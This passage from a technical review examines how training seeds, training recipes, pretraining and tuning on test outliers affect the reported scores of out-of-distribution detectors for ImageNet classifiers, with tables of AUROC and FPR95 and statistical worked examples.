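Networks from separate runs also combined better than copies of one network with slightly changed weights, which supports the view that independently trained networks contain different information. The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. The paper proves that an average of linear classifiers has a smaller gap between its accuracy on familiar and on shifted data, but the proof assumes that the classifiers' weights all point in nearly the same direction, in which case averaging them would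 change little. The theorem also concerns classification accuracy, not detection.

Averaging across several networks makes a better detector but requires running all of them on every image. It doesn't show how well the detector works on the single network that most users have.

### Randomness in the detector itself

A detector with random parts of its own can give different results on the same network. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) measured this variation separately in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*. Their detector trains small additional networks on a classifier's features and compares them with their untrained copies. Familiar images should activate the parts that training has changed. The small networks start from random weights, so the experiments used five detector seeds for each of three trained backbones. Results varied less between detector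 seeds than between backbones.

That result applies to the benchmarks with three backbones. Only one backbone was available for ImageNet-1K, so the detector's AUROC of 78.52% in the full-spectrum test, 2.24 points above the next best, has no error bar for variation between training seeds.

The Mahalanobis detector in the study by Fang and colleagues combines several layers, using weights fitted on 500 randomly chosen images and altered versions of them. Some of its 7.89-point standard deviation on Textures could come from the choice of images, and the experiment can't separate that from differences between training runs.

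Language models add a larger source of randomness. EOE, a method for image-text models, prompts a language model for categories that outliers might belong to and uses them as negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues generated 30 lists of these categories with GPT-5.4 and, for each list, averaged FPR95 over eight image-text models. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of mislabeled validation images, the mean was 70.2% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points between lists. On iNaturalist plants, it was 29.8% with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. Averaging over eight models didn't remove this variation because all eight used the same list each time.

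On Fi-ImageNet-1k, EOE's mean is 4.4 points better than the 74.6% for NegLabel's fixed word list. If results from different lists follow a bell curve, about three lists in ten would still make EOE worse than NegLabel. Results with GPT-5.4's list of easily confused categories vary much less, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points. This may be partly because that list has nearly 20,000 names, so it depends less on any single answer than EOE's list of 500.

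The results of few-shot methods also vary with the choice of training photographs, for example when a method adapts CLIP with one photograph per class. The standard deviations of up to 3.1 points for the few-shot methods FA and SCT don't include the variation that would come from training CLIP again.

### The sample of test images

The third source of variation is the choice of test images. With the network, detector and threshold fixed, each outlier is either accepted or rejected, so FPR95 is a simple proportion. Its standard error for a true rate p and n images is

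SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an FPR95 of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, for a set of 10,000 images such as iNaturalist. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, it is 1.9 points. The 95% intervals are about ± 1.0 and ± 3.8 points, respectively.

Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random subsets of 655 images from other outlier sets. With EVA-02, the standard deviation of FPR95 between subsets ranged from 0.43 points on the plants, where FPR95 is only 1.2%, to 1.89 points on the hardest set. These values agree with the formula to within 0.1 points after a correction for drawing from a finite set. The 21 detectors ranked much the same on these small subsets as on the full set, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 or higher.

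For the logit scores, the training seed usually matters more than the sample of images. On plants, the energy score's standard deviation over the five ResNets is 1.45 points. All five were tested on the same images, so this figure excludes the sampling error of 0.5 points. Including it raises the standard deviation only to √(1.45² + 0.5²), or 1.53. The softmax score on Places is an exception, since it varies by only 0.25 points across seeds and has a sampling error of 0.45.

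However, the formula treats every image as an independent draw, which is appropriate for estimating performance on more images of the same kinds. A user may care more about new kinds of outliers. NINCO has 5,879 images but only 64 classes, which differ widely in difficulty. If the acceptance rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of, say, 30 points, a different random choice of 64 classes would move the average by about 30 / √64, or 3.75 points. The formula gives only 0.6 points. Adding more photographs of the same 64 classes would not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of classes.

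### Why detectors should be compared in pairs

Post-hoc detectors have an advantage over methods that need their own training because researchers can run them all on the same networks. A network that happens to be bad for one logit score is usually bad for the others too, so the difference between two scores' results can vary far less between training runs than either result does.

In this study, ODIN only divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, without changing the pixels. Across the five ResNets, its average FPR95 is 58.36% and the energy score's is 57.92%, a gap of 0.44 points. Each method's FPR95 varies by nearly a point between runs. If the two sets of results came from unrelated networks, the 95% interval for the gap would be 0.44 ± 1.3 points, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

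Subtracting one score's result from the other's within each network changes the interval to 0.44 ± 0.21, which excludes zero. The energy score is better on all five networks, by 0.28 to 0.67 points, and the standard deviation of these differences is only 0.17. The two results have a correlation of 0.99 across the networks.

Even if it is reliable, a difference of half a point of FPR95 matters little in practice, and the two detectors have the same AUROC, 86.8%. Winning on all five networks also doesn't by itself prove that one detector is better, because if the two were equally good, one of them would still win all five comparisons by luck about 6% of the time.

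Pairing two detectors on the same networks helps little when they respond to different properties of those networks. For RankFeat and the energy score on the DenseNets, the difference has a standard deviation of 11.9 points, almost as large as RankFeat's own 12.4. Narrowing the interval for that difference would require more networks.

Published tables usually give a mean and a standard deviation for each detector, which isn't enough to compute a paired interval. Readers also need either the result for each run, as Fang and colleagues provide, or the standard deviation of the differences. For example, ReAct averaged 1.47 points below softmax on near outliers for ImageNet-200. Both were tested on the same three networks, but the means and standard deviations don't show whether ReAct was worse on all three.

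Canevaro and colleagues tested differences between detectors with Welch's t-test, which assumes independent samples, although the post-hoc detectors in their comparison used the same three backbones. On CIFAR-100, their detector's average AUROC of 83.44% is almost four points above ODIN's 79.49%, yet they report the difference as not significant. The standard deviation they give for the 83.44% average, 1.99, is also too large. It matches the root mean square of the deviations on the six outlier sets, but the standard deviation of an average over six sets can't exceed the mean of their six deviations, which is 1.24.

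Detectors compared on the same checkpoint are also run on the same test images, so researchers can pair the results image by image. Suppose detector A accepts 4,000 of 10,000 outliers and detector B accepts 3,900. If researchers treat these as separate samples, the one-point gap has a standard error of 0.7 points. But if the detectors disagree on only 300 images, with A alone accepting 200 and B alone accepting 100, the standard error is about 0.17 points, and the gap is clearly real for that network. A different training run could still reverse it. The Catalyst paper reports that SCALE leads ASH by 0.94 points on one ResNet-50, and image-level pairing could show at most that SCALE is better on that ResNet-50.

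Older work on small images shows how much chance can affect comparisons between methods when the results are not paired. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a common test that randomly divides the classes of one dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones, trains a network on the familiar ones, and repeats this up to five times. They ran 1,000 such experiments for each of five methods on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They then repeatedly drew five results per method and recorded which method had the best average.

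No method won consistently, with the wins split among ODIN, softmax with rescaled logits, and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class after training. On Tiny ImageNet, measured by AUPR with outliers as the positives, each of the five methods, including plain softmax, had more than a 15% chance of coming first. In an additional test on handwritten digits, scores varied considerably between seeds even with the same class split.

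The ImageNet-1K benchmarks fix the classes and the outlier sets, which removes the largest extra source of random variation in that design. Across ten networks, the order of the logit scores is also steadier than the order Kirchheim and colleagues found among their methods. Methods that change the training, however, cannot be compared on a shared checkpoint. On ImageNet-200, CIDER, which trains the features to form tight clusters by class, has a near AUROC of 80.58% with a standard deviation of 1.75 over three runs. Its 95% interval of ± 4.3 points includes the scores of most post-hoc detectors in the benchmark. On ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD lists CIDER's near AUROC as 68.97%, from a single run.

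## How much do architecture, training recipe and pretraining matter?

Two networks trained with the same code can score differently by chance. Scores can vary much more between networks with different architectures, training methods or pretraining data, and the best detector for one network may be a poor choice for another.

### Transformers and ResNets

Zhang and colleagues ran the OpenOOD benchmark on three public classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. A ResNet applies small filters across the image, while a transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T classify ImageNet images with 81.14% and 81.59% accuracy, compared with 76.18% for ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues expected the transformers to detect outliers better too, but found no clear improvement.

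Despite the overall tie, some detectors perform very differently on the ResNet-50 and the transformers. ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc detectors on the ResNet-50, are much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis is much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have tailored most detectors to convolutional networks. ReAct fits this explanation because it targets the feature spikes of a ResNet-50. ASH does too, because many transformers have negative features, which can distort its multiplier.

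However, the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The public transformers were also trained with a newer recipe that uses stronger regularization than the ResNet-50's, and this change in recipe alone can weaken detection.

A larger comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues in 2023 supports the same conclusion. They tested 12 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K, six transformers and six convolutional networks, with 11 detectors each on NINCO. With the best detector for each network, the transformers accept 60.2% of outliers on average and the convolutional networks 59.0%, measured by FPR95 averaged over NINCO's 64 classes.

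### Data augmentation

Augmentation alters the training images, for example by recoloring them, without changing their labels. Zhang and colleagues compared six augmentation methods with standard training on a ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of these methods.

| Training | Accuracy | Softmax, near | ReAct, near | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.18 | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
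| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 | 79.94 | 82.16 | 96.05 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 | 78.30 | 79.81 | 95.01 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 | 79.12 | 78.92 | 92.17 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 | 76.70 | 78.21 | 94.90 |

AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 3.99 points, the largest gain in the comparison. It raises the softmax score's AUROC by only 1.47 points. On far outliers, AugMix is the only one of the six methods that improves ASH, and the gain is just 0.31 points.

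Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images push the network toward features that matter for the class and away from patterns that only happen to appear with it. Outliers with these patterns would then activate fewer features.

The size of the AugMix gain on ImageNet-1K is uncertain because it was measured on a single checkpoint. On ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs, AugMix raises ASH's near AUROC by only 0.49 points, from 82.38% to 82.87%. ImageNet-200 uses a smaller network and fewer classes, so the gain on ImageNet-1K may differ.

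AugMix also helps in the full-spectrum test, where the ID images include altered ones. It raises the near-OOD AUROC of the SHE detector from 61.21% to 69.66%. Training on distorted photographs probably makes the detector less likely to mistake altered ID images for OOD ones.

Training methods designed for outlier detection compare less well with post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of these methods on ImageNet-1K without training outliers. The highest AUROC was 76.52% on near outliers and 92.18% on far outliers, and the post-hoc detector ASH beat both with an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, two of the training methods beat the best post-hoc detectors by about two to three points. The ImageNet-1K results may understate these methods, because some got only a short round of extra training.

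### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

*One Model, Many Behaviors*, a 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, isolates the effect of training by keeping the architecture and the training images fixed. It compares 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained on ImageNet-1K and none of them for outlier detection:

- one network with the original recipe
- 15 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network (one of these has an alteration size of zero)
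- 22 with different augmentations
- seven that first learned features by comparing images with one another, and then got a classification layer
- ten with newer recipes that combine several techniques for higher accuracy
- one with random, untrained filters

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each checkpoint, retuning the detectors' settings each time. Their eight outlier sets are OpenOOD's five, two sets of small grayscale images (digits and clothing), and synthetic images. The table shows AUROC for some of the checkpoints, averaged over all detectors and outlier sets.

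| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

Detection improves with accuracy up to about the level of the original recipe and then gets worse. The most accurate checkpoint, TorchVision 2, has an AUROC almost 15 points below the original's. The two timm recipes, named after a public model library, have nearly the same accuracy but differ by nine points in AUROC.

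Krumpl and colleagues describe the decline as slight, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and AUROC for checkpoints at or above the original accuracy. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.) They computed it over every combination of checkpoint, detector and outlier group, so the large differences in AUROC between detectors and between outlier groups weaken the correlation. Averaging AUROC for each of these 27 checkpoints first gives a correlation of about −0.58.

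Higher accuracy itself is unlikely to be the cause, since AugMix and AutoAugment improve both accuracy and detection. The losses come with particular techniques.

The study has only one checkpoint per recipe, so small gaps are weak evidence that the recipes differ. For the logit scores, however, gaps of 5 to 15 points are far larger than the variation between seeds. Two entries, StyleAugment and a recipe listed under another name, have the same accuracy and calibration error to two decimals and nearly the same AUROC, so they are probably the same network.

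### How much comes from the recipe and how much from the detector

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC into parts, using an analysis of variance.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Outlier group (near, far, grayscale, synthetic) | 34.2 |
| Match between recipe and detector | 21.1 |
| Recipe alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| Other interactions | 17.4 |
| Residual | 10.6 |

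"Recipe alone" measures how much checkpoints differ when averaged over all detectors, and "detector alone" measures how much detectors differ when averaged over all checkpoints. The match between recipe and detector matters more than both combined, so finding the best detector for one network only partly helps in choosing one for another.

The shares depend on which tests are used. The match accounts for about a third of the variation without the near outliers, on which all detectors do poorly, but its share falls to 16.5% without the far outliers. The shares also depend on the choice of recipes, because several of the 15 adversarially trained checkpoints have very low accuracy. Since each recipe has only one checkpoint, the share for the match also includes chance differences between training runs.

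### Why mixed and smoothed labels hurt detection

MixUp trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, such as 70% dog and 30% car. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label according to the area each image covers. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over the others. All three discourage the network from giving any class a very high logit.

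*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) finds that newer torchvision checkpoints are more accurate but worse at detection mainly because of label smoothing and MixUp, and reports that the other augmentations in the recipe have little effect. Both techniques lower the highest logit more for ID images than for outliers. For example, if a typical husky's top logit falls from 12 to 8 and a typical outlier's from 7 to 6, the gap that a logit detector relies on shrinks from 5 to 2.

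Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern on the iNaturalist plants. Their figures follow OpenOOD's version of FPR95, which counts rejected ImageNet images.

| Recipe | Maximum logit, FPR95 (%) | ReAct, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

The TorchVision 2 training recipe combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing with other techniques. ReAct, which caps activations, nearly halves the error of the maximum logit on the original network but increases it on the TorchVision 2 network. The total variance of the features is 4.2 times as large in the original network, and near-zero features are over a hundred times as common in the TorchVision 2 network. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on changes gradually from recipe to recipe, so the cap no longer removes what it was meant to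 remove.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had already recorded a similar failure in 2023. On a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original recipe, ReAct accepted 97.4% of NINCO outliers as in-distribution, which is worse than chance.

RegMixup, which adds MixUp to ordinary training as a regularizer instead of replacing it, loses much less AUROC than MixUp. It averages 88.14% in the 56-checkpoint study, compared with 84.13% for MixUp.

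### Why accuracy predicts some scores

For softmax, a link between accuracy and detection is almost built in. A classifier is usually less confident on ID images that it gets wrong, and these are the ones that softmax confuses with outliers. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images:

| Detector | Correct ID images vs. outliers | Misclassified ID images vs. outliers |
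|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

If these softmax values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 2.3 points of AUROC by moving a tenth of the ID images into the easier, correctly classified group. GRAM would gain nothing from this because it compares statistics of activations at several depths and doesn't use the classifier's confidence directly.

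In the 2023 NINCO comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, across architectures, detection errors with softmax fall roughly linearly as accuracy rises. But when each network uses its best detector, the 12 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K all accept between 53.7% and 64.1% of outliers, despite accuracies ranging from 77.7% to 85.1%.

ID accuracy predicts OOD detection performance much better among CLIP models that have had no further training on the ID images. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) found that it explained over 92% of the variation in detection performance across such models on four benchmarks. These models all learn from images paired with text, so a more accurate one tends to be a better model of the same kind. The ResNet-50 recipes, by contrast, change the network's confidence scores in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

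### Detectors that work across recipes

Krumpl and colleagues ranked all 21 detectors on each checkpoint and averaged the ranks to see which were dependable. SCALE has the best average rank, 5.15, but its results vary widely between checkpoints. GRAM has an average rank of 6.54 and a narrower confidence interval. Its AUROC averages only 1.74 points lower on the other checkpoints than on the original.

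GRAM's good result is surprising because OpenOOD v1.5 reports a near-OOD AUROC of only 61.70% for it on the original ResNet-50. The 2026 study uses a different implementation, which follows the original method more closely and reads the intermediate layers. The study's outlier sets also include digits and synthetic images, which early layers detect well, so GRAM's average is a weaker measure of how well it detects unfamiliar animals.

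Krumpl and colleagues recommend the leading benchmark detectors for networks with ordinary training, and distance or statistics-based detectors, such as k-nearest neighbors and relative Mahalanobis, for networks with strong regularization. Their small test with four ViT-B/16 transformers supports this advice: the distance-based detectors still performed well, while the activation-shaping ones did much worse.

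Another option is to predict the right detector from the network itself, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, first posted in November 2025) does using measures of neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, the features of each class's training images shrink to a single point, the class averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. Detectors that measure distance to class averages or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, while gradient-based detectors and those that model the overall shape of the features did better on less collapsed ones.

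Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model that uses eight collapse measures to shortlist detectors for a new network, without using any outliers for that network. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18s. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the average loss relative to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. Both are convolutional networks, and the main experiments use small images from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, so the result doesn't yet show that the method can choose a detector for an ImageNet-1K transformer.

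### Pretraining on larger collections

Many classifiers are pretrained on a larger dataset before they are trained on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several kinds of pretraining in 2023. The table gives the share of NINCO outliers accepted as in-distribution, averaged over the 64 NINCO classes. All the networks had their final training on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy (%) | Softmax (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Best of 11 detectors (%) |
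|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.6 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 49.1 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 40.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8 | 63.2 | 87.4 | 55.7 |

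Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has thousands of labeled categories, halves the ViT's detection error with the best detector. With CLIP pretraining instead, the same architecture is slightly more accurate but accepts almost twice as many outliers. Pretraining on the 300 million images of JFT-300M raises the EfficientNet's accuracy but doesn't improve its best detection result. The kind of pretraining therefore matters more than the resulting accuracy or the number of images.

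Mahalanobis is the best detector on the ViT with ImageNet-21K pretraining, but it does worse than softmax on 11 of the 26 fine-tuned or ImageNet-only networks in the comparison. A relative cosine score, which compares only the direction of an image's features with the class averages, beats softmax on 23 of the 26. This suggests that Mahalanobis often does worse because of the length of the feature vectors, a problem that Mahalanobis++ addressed in 2025. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also conclude that normalizing the features resolves much of the detector's instability on ImageNet.

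### Blank and synthetic images

A detector that finds unfamiliar animals can still accept a blank image as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images, including all-black images, all-white images and random noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of a set. They left these results out of the NINCO average so that good results elsewhere wouldn't hide a failure on black images.

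ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. The cosine scores failed several tests on only seven. On a ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and gray image, with or without ImageNet-21K pretraining. On the ViT with ImageNet-21K pretraining, Mahalanobis rejected all of these images, but ViM accepted every white image and 46% of the gray ones.

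Such images can reach a real system through a broken or covered camera, but a separate check for blank frames can easily catch them. Failing on them therefore counts less against a detector than a poor NINCO score, provided the user knows about the failure.

### Self-supervised networks

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images without labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features and compared it with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier and with CLIP, all with a ViT-Base backbone. DINOv2 was clearly better than the ordinary classifier at classifying images and at detecting near and far outliers, in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. CLIP, given only the class names, was much better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers, but its results on near outliers were mixed.

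Scaling up this approach has helped only a little on the hardest outliers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, DINOv3-7B still missed almost two thirds of the outliers and barely beat the much smaller EVA-02.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of out-of-distribution detection to the number of classes, because more classes need more complicated boundaries. Its method splits the features into subspaces to simplify those boundaries, and adds a form of MixUp that adjusts the blending to how hard each category is to learn. The paper reports large gains over its baselines. These gains are compatible with the finding that MixUp hurts ordinary ResNets, since both the starting network and the blending differ.

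### Have pretrained networks already seen the outliers?

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have trained on categories that count as unknown in a test. SSB-hard, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O all come from ImageNet-21K, so a good score on them could partly reflect labels used in pretraining. The OpenOOD comparison of ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T avoids this problem because all three networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

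NINCO allows a partial test of whether pretraining helps by making the outlier classes familiar, although most of its images come from outside ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 55 of its 64 classes overlap with an ImageNet-21K class. If familiarity is the main reason pretraining helps, it should help more on those 55 than on the other nine. They saw no substantial difference between the groups, but their results for seven architectures, each tested with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, vary more than that suggests. The table shows how many percentage points pretraining takes off the share of outliers accepted as in-distribution, averaged over the seven architectures.

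| Detector | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With softmax, pretraining helps about twice as much on the overlapping classes, and all seven architectures gain more there. With Mahalanobis, it helps more on the non-overlapping classes. Pretraining clearly helps with classes outside ImageNet-21K too, so familiarity can't fully explain the benefit. But nine classes are too few to measure how much familiarity contributes, and they may differ from the others in difficulty.

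Pretraining on a category doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as out-of-distribution. Galápagos fur seals, one of the overlapping classes in NINCO, are an example. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K labels 92% of them as fur seals, but after the ViT is fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepts nearly all of them as in-distribution. Fine-tuning may have removed the information that distinguishes fur seals from the features, or the detector may fail to use it.

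Researchers can't run the same class-by-class check on CLIP, because its training data have no fixed list of categories. A cleaner experiment would pretrain two networks on ImageNet-21K, one without the test categories, and compare their scores on those categories.

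## Can tuning on outliers inflate the reported scores?

Many detectors have constants that someone must choose, such as the percentile at which ReAct caps the features. A researcher who tries many values and keeps the one that works best on the test outliers will report a better score than users get on other kinds of outliers. The same can happen when a method learns weights from outliers, and the inflation can be larger because weights can fit those outliers more closely than a single constant can.

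### Constants chosen for each outlier set

ODIN has two constants, the number that divides the logits and the size of the pixel change. For each outlier set, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set aside 1,000 images, tried 10 divisors and 21 pixel-change sizes, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images of the same set. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gives the method a separate pixel-change size for each outlier set. A deployed detector can have only one, because its user doesn't know where the next outlier will come from.

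Liang, Li and Srikant thought the choice of tuning set was unimportant, and most of their results support this. Using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, they tuned ODIN on one outlier set and tested it on the others. The exception was a set of small patches cut from scene photographs, where FPR95 was 8.1% after tuning on other patches and 13.8% after tuning on any other set. Plain softmax had an FPR95 of 39.3% on the patches, so set-specific tuning accounts for less than a fifth of ODIN's gain there. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the AUROC of both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector depends on the tuning set.

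The risk is much greater for methods that learn more than two numbers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets: one of familiar images, one of outliers for fitting the detector, and one of different outliers for testing it. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the first two. It was almost perfect on new images from those sets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third, where guessing gives 50%. Across 308 combinations of small-image datasets, the older two-dataset test overstated accuracy most for the most flexible methods.

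In their GradNorm comparison on ImageNet-1K, Huang and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis baseline's layer weights on 500 ImageNet images and a set of adversarial examples, without using the test outliers. They also left out ODIN's input perturbation because it didn't improve detection on ImageNet.

### Separate validation outliers

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues call tuning on test outliers an erroneous practice that makes results too optimistic. They name ODIN, the original Mahalanobis detector, *Generalized ODIN* and OpenGAN as methods that set constants using test samples. This seems wrong for *Generalized ODIN*, at least with respect to outliers, because that method chooses its pixel change using only in-distribution images.

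One remedy is to tune on validation outliers that share no class with the test outliers. OpenOOD's software tries each setting on the validation images, keeps the one with the best AUROC, and uses it for every test set. The validation outliers are images from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes for CIFAR, and the held-out part of OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1K.

The rest of OpenImage-O is a test set. Its classes differ from those of the validation images, but both sets come from the same source. Photographs from one collection can share a typical framing, image quality or mix of subjects, so a setting that suits the validation images may also suit the test images.

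For ReAct, the overlap does not seem to inflate the score. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* includes results for ReAct tuned on Gaussian noise, which resembles none of the test sets. Its AUROC on a ResNet-50, averaged over OpenOOD's five sets, is 87.2%. OpenOOD's own result for ReAct, tuned on OpenImage-O images, also averages 87.2%, and the energy score averages 84.0%.

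Tuning on artificial outliers instead of real ones has a drawback, because the results depend on the type of artificial outlier. When ReAct is tuned on adversarial examples instead of noise, its average on the ResNet-50 is 85.0%, which removes about 70% of its lead over the energy score. On a MobileNet-V2, adversarial examples give a higher average than noise (81.8% against 79.8%), so someone without any real outliers couldn't tell which type to use.

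### Testing on a set the detector has never seen

Lee and Kang measured how much of the gain from fitting on outliers survives a change of outlier set. They used OpenOOD's five sets and 11 public ImageNet-1K checkpoints, including ResNets, a MobileNet and several transformers. They split the in-distribution images into halves A and B, and each outlier set t into halves t_a and t_b. For every set t, they fitted the same kind of rule twice:

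w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and t_a

h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and the first halves of all the other sets

The inflation is the average gap over the sets in the benchmark, T:

I = (1/|T|) Σ_t [w(t) − h(t)]

If t is NINCO, the first rule is tuned on half of NINCO and the second on SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Both are tested on the same unseen NINCO images, so they differ only in the outliers used for tuning. Splitting the images can reveal that a rule has memorized individual photographs, but not that it has merely learned to recognize NINCO.

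To judge the gains, Lee and Kang needed a strong score with nothing to tune. They built one, VarRatio, from the squared Mahalanobis++ distances d_c between an image and each class. With the sign reversed so that familiar images score higher, it is

S(x) = ln Var_c(d_c) − ln min_c(d_c)

A familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others. With three classes, distances of 1, 9 and 11 have a variance of 18.7 and give a score of 2.9. Distances of 5, 7 and 9 have the same average, but their variance is only 2.7 and their score is −0.6.

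The table shows AUROC averaged over the 11 networks. A "channel" is one number per image, such as the distance to the nearest class, the energy score or the gap between the two highest logits. "Whitened features" are the full feature vector, divided by its length and rescaled so that ImageNet features vary about equally in every direction.

| What the researchers fitted | Fitted numbers | Reported AUROC (%) | AUROC on unseen sets (%) | Inflation (points) |
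|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 |
| One constant, chosen on OpenImage-O | 1 | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 |
| One constant, chosen separately for each test set | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 |
| Linear fit on 13 channels | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 |
| Neural network on 13 channels | about 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 |
| Linear fit on whitened features | 512 to 2,048 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 |

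The linear fit on whitened features beats VarRatio by 9.78 points on outliers it was fitted to, but by only 2.52 points on an unseen set. Its FPR95 is 4.98% on a set it was fitted to and 35.32% on an unseen one, compared with 41.70% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit scores 94.51% on outliers it was fitted to but 74.70% on an unseen set, which is six points below VarRatio.

The 98.91% is also suspicious because a detector that relied only on whether an image shows an ImageNet object would average about 92.5% on these five sets, at the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated. A detector can score far above that only by separating images on some other basis, such as the collection they come from.

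The inflation is largest on SSB-hard, at 15.13 points for this fit, so the high score that Long and colleagues' linear probe gets on that set is probably inflated too.

A detector with only one tuned constant can't learn much about a dataset. Lee and Kang's detector takes the nearest class distance and subtracts α times the variance of the distances. Choosing α on OpenImage-O did not inflate scores on average, and no network's score changed by more than 0.28 points. This is evidence for OpenOOD's procedure, although OpenImage-O is also one of the five test sets, so the average would show only a fifth of any advantage there. Choosing α separately for each test set, as ODIN's tuning did, inflated AUROC by 0.52 points on average and by 1.97 on the worst network.

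On ImageNet, linear fits with more than one constant still beat VarRatio on unseen sets, by 1.0 point with 13 channels and 2.5 points with whitened features. Their reported gain, however, is about three to four times the real one. Lee and Kang accept choosing one constant on a validation set but conclude that every larger fit fails, which is too harsh for ImageNet.

### Why knowing the class matters

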